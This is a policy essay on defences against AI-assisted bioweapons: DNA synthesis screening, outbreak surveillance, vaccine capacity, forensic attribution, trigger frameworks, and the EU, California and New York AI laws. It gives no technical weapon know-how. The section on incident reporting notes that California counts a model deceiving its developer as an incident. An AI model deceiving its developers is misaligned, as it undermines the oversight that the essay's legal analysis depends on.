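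The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test suppliers of synthetic DNA, which mostly attested to their own compliance under the 2024 framework. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls this change real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

But the policy covers only people who take federal research money, and the novice whom planners worry about is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway. Some probably will, since one system is simpler to run than two. NTI points out that they don't have to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

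Uncertain funding is another weakness. NIST has about eleven months to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both software and suppliers, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy isn't sure NIST will get the money. A future president could also revise the policy, as Trump did with the last one.

A law would fix most of these problems, and two bipartisan bills are before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as still in committee after its introduction on 31 August, and Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate bill had not advanced since January. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier and gives the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress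 ends in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Many others also support mandatory screening of DNA orders. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces an open letter from June whose signatories include biologists, technologists, former White House officials and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. AI executives have an obvious reason to like a rule that applies to another industry, but the major American DNA suppliers want it too, because companies that screen orders currently compete against rivals that don't.

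Other governments are also promoting the screening of orders for synthetic nucleic acids. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require suppliers across the EU to screen if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This should work for large exporters, but it gives companies that sell only in their own countries no reason to start screening.

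*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening. By 2030 the funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would seriously hinder a novice, but it would be far from certain to stop one.

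Sentinel Bio also concedes that screening may prove less robust than it had hoped, and says it would give lower priority to measures it has long championed if the evidence changed. It is starting work on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories, and on ways to report warning signs to the police. Since one of screening's main funders is preparing for the chance that it falls short, governments should not rely on screening alone.

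### Finding outbreaks early

Surveillance was the first choice of the players in RAND's Viral Uplift exercises. It helps against any contagious agent but does little against a chemical attack, because people notice such an attack at once.

Early detection helps because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner is about a seventh of the size. Contact tracing may be feasible with 1,000 cases when it would be hopeless with 7,000.

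Ordinary tests look for particular pathogens, so they could miss a novel weapon. Planners therefore favour metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. Laboratories must then pick out the few worrying sequences from an enormous number of harmless ones, and AI could help.

Harvard's Belfer Center describes American outbreak detection as too reactive, since health systems often identify a threat after it has begun to spread. The centre's report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) calls for legal minimums for how much of the country surveillance covers and how fast it detects a threat. It also proposes a trust fund that would pay for monitoring over several years and release emergency money automatically. The automatic release is a good idea. Officials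 in RAND's European exercises spent their time arguing about whether they had a crisis, and emergency money would arrive late if they had to agree on that first.

Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy promised a national biosurveillance network and put total government spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year. In the EU, a revised wastewater directive that came into force in January 2025 requires health and water authorities to cooperate on monitoring for pathogens. Both measures would help against an AI-assisted attack, though neither had much to do with AI.

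### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines and treatments reduce the damage term in the risk formula. Governments can develop and stockpile them in advance for known agents. The weapon in Anthropic's novel-weapon scenario does not exist yet, so the aim there is to make a vaccine quickly. That means studying whole families of viruses beforehand and keeping factories and clinical trials ready.

Production capacity limits the benefit of developing a vaccine faster. In the model behind the Munich exercise, the vaccine arrived on day 400 and factories made four million doses a day. At that rate, a vaccine that arrived on day 100, which is CEPI's target, would have given the world 1.2 billion more doses by day 400, enough for one dose for about 15% of the population. Those doses would save many lives, but most people would still be unvaccinated.

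Sherwood-Randall and colleagues address both production and speed. For production, they propose a reserve of biotechnology companies that would commit factories, computing power and staff for emergencies. It is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines commit aircraft to the military. For speed, they want a national authority for emergency clinical trials, and contracts with major hospitals that the government negotiates in advance. Paying for capacity that sits idle in most years is expensive, so finance ministries looking for savings may try to cut it.

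The UK launched the international 100-day target during its G7 presidency in 2021. The EU created a health emergency authority, HERA, the same year and gave it about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. The mRNA method produced Covid-19 vaccines faster than anyone had made a vaccine before, but in August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

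AI could also help with defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats to biosecurity. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, are setting up a workshop and a longer study on countermeasures against biological agents designed with AI. Designing a candidate drug faster is useful, but much of the time needed to produce a drug goes to testing it on people and manufacturing it.

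### Tracing the source

After an outbreak, investigators try to establish whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. Identifying the attacker matters most for deterring states and organised groups, because a threat to retaliate means little if nobody can tell who attacked. It does less to deter a lone attacker who doesn't expect to survive.

Investigators can look for traces of engineering in a biological agent's genetic material and compare them with the usual methods of known laboratories. The US intelligence community's research agency has a programme called FELIX for this work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn it into a permanent service, with a reference library covering laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens. They also want tools that recognise biological agents designed largely by AI.

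Biological design tools could mark their output so that investigators can trace it, but only if developers build this in. Many of the tools with the most potential for misuse are open source and have few safeguards, so investigators should not expect too much from marking.

Even good forensic evidence may not settle who was responsible for an attack. US intelligence agencies still disagreed about the origin of Covid-19 five years after it appeared, partly because China did not share everything investigators wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but they need access to the site. A government that plans to deter attacks through attribution should therefore expect investigations to take months and leave doubts.

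### Putting the layers together

Several groups have tried to combine these defences into a plan. Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July update to its technology programme, made AI the programme's sixteenth priority. The Commission, a group of American former officials and experts, wants investment in six areas:

- disease surveillance and forecasting with AI
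- diagnosis, countermeasures and response planning
- forensics and attribution
- marking and tracing the output of biological design tools
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
- screening at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and benchtop machines

The list is sensible, but it doesn't include costs or rank the items, so it won't help a government that can afford only two of the six. The Commission also makes the threat sound better established than it is. It cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans with AI, but leaves out Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better at completing the core tasks. The Commission's best point is that AI developers need to know more about biological threats to build good safeguards, and government departments need access to the strongest models to understand what those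 models can do.

In January 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 people to Washington for two days, including AI researchers, biosecurity experts and ethicists. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings published in May, describes how small teams each took a part of the problem, such as model capabilities or weaknesses in supply chains, and proposed ways to reduce the risk. The teams also had to say what each idea depended on, how it could fail and who would be responsible for it. Asking how a measure could fail is an improvement on most lists of recommendations. The meeting could produce ideas worth testing, but it was too short and small to show that they work.

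Steph Guerra, who helped produce those proceedings, then led a larger RAND report, published in August 2026. It proposes nine defences in four groups. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes these as managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. The report concentrates on preventing a release and covers only events at least about ten times as bad as Covid-19. Anthropic's scenario for novel weapons uses the same scale.

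Guerra's team sorted attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose science nearly matches America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the team found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly will not stop a state, which a government has to deter instead. The team also found that some ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

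This partly settles the dispute over whether to plan for lone actors or states. Each side can be right about the attacker it has in mind, and money spent defending against one gives little protection against the other. DNA screening and classifiers are meant for people who can be blocked, while attribution, intelligence and preparedness are meant for governments that weigh what they would gain and lose.

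Deterrence does not always stop states from developing biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, for nearly two decades. Deterrence may have stopped it from using the weapons, but when a weapon could start a pandemic by accident, most of the danger comes from the programme itself.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are more sceptical about traditional deterrence. They think attribution will often be too slow or too contested for threats of punishment to work, and that controls on technology will not fully stop it from spreading. Their alternative, "deterrence by resilience", is to recover so quickly that an attack gains the attacker little. This could influence a state that wants a military advantage, but not a group that only wants to kill people. Nobody has good evidence on whether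 vaccine factories deter anyone, but they would be worth building anyway because they would save lives in any pandemic.

ScholarPeer also reports a proposal to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. Suppose one harmless user in a thousand asks an AI model suspicious questions and one in a thousand places a suspicious DNA order. If the two are unrelated, only one harmless user in a million does both, so a person who does both deserves a much closer look. In practice they are related, because virologists do both for work, so the benefit would be smaller. Pooling also means sharing people's private conversations and purchases, so it needs firm legal limits on who can see them.

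The hardest of the nine defences take more than four years to build, and several are weaker if the United States acts alone. AI models change every few months, so a government that waits for proof of danger before it starts building will be years late, as Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. She was responding to research published in *Science* in August, in which AI models designed new viruses that infect only bacteria. She wants the defences in place before someone shows that AI can design more dangerous viruses.

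### What the EU, California and New York require

These public defences place no requirements on AI developers. Until recently, developers set their own requirements in safety frameworks they could rewrite at will. Three sets of rules now turn parts of those frameworks into legal duties.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it defines broadly as large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety or society as a whole, without setting a threshold for deaths. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply, and names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one of four risks they must always assess. Under the code, a model poses a CBRN risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. This definition roughly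 covers both of Anthropic's scenarios, the novice and the expert team. The code also covers accidents, which the companies' own tiers mostly leave out.

A developer that signs the code has to define risk tiers in advance, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and normally bring in independent evaluators. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 complained that they could find no outside assessment of its biological risks, which the code would require under a strict reading. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, but it still has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

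California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk more precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model has to provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. Information that is already public in much the same form does not count. OpenAI's Governance Framework uses nearly the same threshold.

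The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not require any particular test or safeguard. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

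Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that made it less strict and brought it close to California's law. The act still has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law, and it creates an office to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
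| Harm it covers | Systemic risk, with no fixed death toll | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Close to California's definition |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

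The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines, even though the deadlines look strict. California's SB 53 broadly defines an incident as an event in which somebody has already been hurt, or a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic probably had no duty under the law to report that its biological classifiers had been off for contractors, because it found no clear misuse. The five September cases would not have qualified either, because nobody was hurt.

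The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed counted a critical failure of technical controls as a reportable incident if it was evidence of increased risk, even if no harm followed. That rule was better for this subject because planners cannot learn from catastrophes, so they need reports of near misses even more than aviation regulators, who learn a great deal from them.

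### The missing federal law

The United States has no federal equivalent. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense noted that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. The Belfer Center adds that the country has no comprehensive regime for securing model weights, auditing developers, reporting incidents or stopping a deployment.

The newest federal step is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed on 6 October 2026. Panjabi says it calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards for biosecurity and other risks. It leaves the companies largely free, as they were before signing, to decide what the safeguards look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

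Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a binding law for models and automated laboratories above set levels of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test for biological risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body such as CAISI would write the standards. To win companies' support, the group also suggests tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit to independent audits.

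The protection from lawsuits is the riskiest part of the offer. The threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that make a company worry about dangers its auditors missed. If passing an audit removes that threat, the audit has to be very good, and current biological tests are not good enough for that.

### Agreeing in advance when to act

Panjabi opens his case for triggers with an example from 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser wanted to know that night whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed to treat sustained person-to-person transmission as the sign of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no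 unusual rise in cases.

The trigger would have forced them to act if the virus had been spreading, and it stopped them from overreacting when it wasn't. Panjabi wants governments to set similar triggers for AI and biology. He proposes three signs to watch for, each with its own measure.

| Sign | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release |
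| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Marking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and benchtop machines |

Each of his signs concerns the step from information to physical work, where he thinks the remaining barriers are. He deliberately leaves out a model answering a dangerous question. His view fits the uplift trials, in which AI helped people much more on paper than in the laboratory.

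The measures are less convincing as responses. A government needs independent testing to find out whether novices can solve expert problems, and tracing tools to know that AI generated a sequence. Both have to exist before the trigger, or nobody will notice it. Wider screening is also worth having now. Panjabi has written a list of things to do immediately, which may be more useful, but it leaves out what a president should do as soon as a sign appears.

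His wording is also vague enough to dispute. Someone could reasonably argue that the UK AI Security Institute's results with novices show the first sign has appeared. Someone else could disagree, citing Active Site's trial or objecting that a trial is not the real world. Companies have had the same trouble with their own thresholds.

Numerical thresholds would help governments, as they would help companies set warning levels. A government could announce, for example, that if 25% of novices in a laboratory trial succeed with an AI model's help and 5% succeed without it, every developer of a comparable model must restrict biological help within 30 days. Trials are slow, so the threshold would be reached late, and a government would also want a faster, rougher sign, such as a sharp rise in reports from AI companies and DNA suppliers.

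Lee applies the same if-then logic to specialised biological tools and includes preparations that governments can make before a tool becomes dangerous. The RAND framework starts from the observation that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances, and that current rules cannot respond in near real time. These tools are harder to regulate than chatbots because many small groups make them and no single company can switch them off.

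Someone also needs the authority to declare that a trigger has been met. In the dispute over Fable, with an agreed trigger, the company and the officials would both have known what to expect, even though the decision might not have been gentler than the Commerce Department's 90-minute deadline.

### Burdens on research

All of this takes up legitimate scientists' time, and almost everyone the rules affect is legitimate. Esvelt expects the new screening policy to create a huge amount of work for universities' biosafety officers. Because one researcher's mistake can count against a whole institution, administrators have good reason to be more cautious than the policy requires.

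The burden of screening on suppliers depends mostly on false alarms. If a company handles 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to review 1,000 harmless orders, which at an hour each takes about half of one person's working year. A large supplier would hardly notice the extra work, but a small one might, so there is a case for NIST or someone else to provide good software cheaply. Sentinel Bio, which supports screening, includes low cost and little friction for legitimate customers among its goals for 2030.

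Restricting biological data could harm science. Guerra is particularly concerned about open-source tools and open data, which come largely from universities and which other scientists use to look for cures. She suggests tiers of access, under which legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. That could work if approval takes days, but many scientists will choose another project if it takes months.

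Sceptics doubt that the threat justifies any of this. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, but biological attacks are extremely rare, so having the skill evidently does not make people want to use it. This is a strong reason to think that attempts are rare, as GovAI's estimate already assumes, but a weaker reason to do nothing. It does favour spending on measures that also help in natural outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who takes roughly this view, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

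### Secrecy and weak enforcement

Some secrecy is unavoidable. Sentinel Bio wants policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers have the weakest checks, which would also keep the public from knowing which ones do a poor job. California lets AI developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, and developers' model reports to the EU's AI Office are not public.

The usual defence of redaction is that regulators can see what the public cannot. This is fair if the regulators have enough biologists to understand what they are reading. California's law requires a developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years, so a dishonest redaction could come to light later. Governments could also let a few outside scientists read the full documents, much as members of Congress could review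 nuclear test results in private.

Enforcement is a bigger worry. SB 53's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of them. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million, but even that is small next to the cost of delaying a major model by several months. Damage to its reputation would probably hurt the company more than the fine, but only if somebody finds the violation.

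The laws also mostly hold companies to their own promises. In California, a developer can comply by following a vague framework but breaks the law if it publishes a demanding one and falls short, so every company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic gave other reasons for loosening its own commitments, but a company's lawyers would now recommend loosening them to reduce legal risk.

A developer can also change its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient. California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published and explained its new wording of CB-2, so a similar change would satisfy that rule. The EU's code is stronger because developers must assess CBRN risk and judge it acceptable before they release a model, regardless of their own frameworks. Developers still write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, but the AI Office can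 challenge those criteria and has been able to seek fines since August 2026. How much the code achieves will depend on whether the Office's staff are willing to challenge a large company's threshold.
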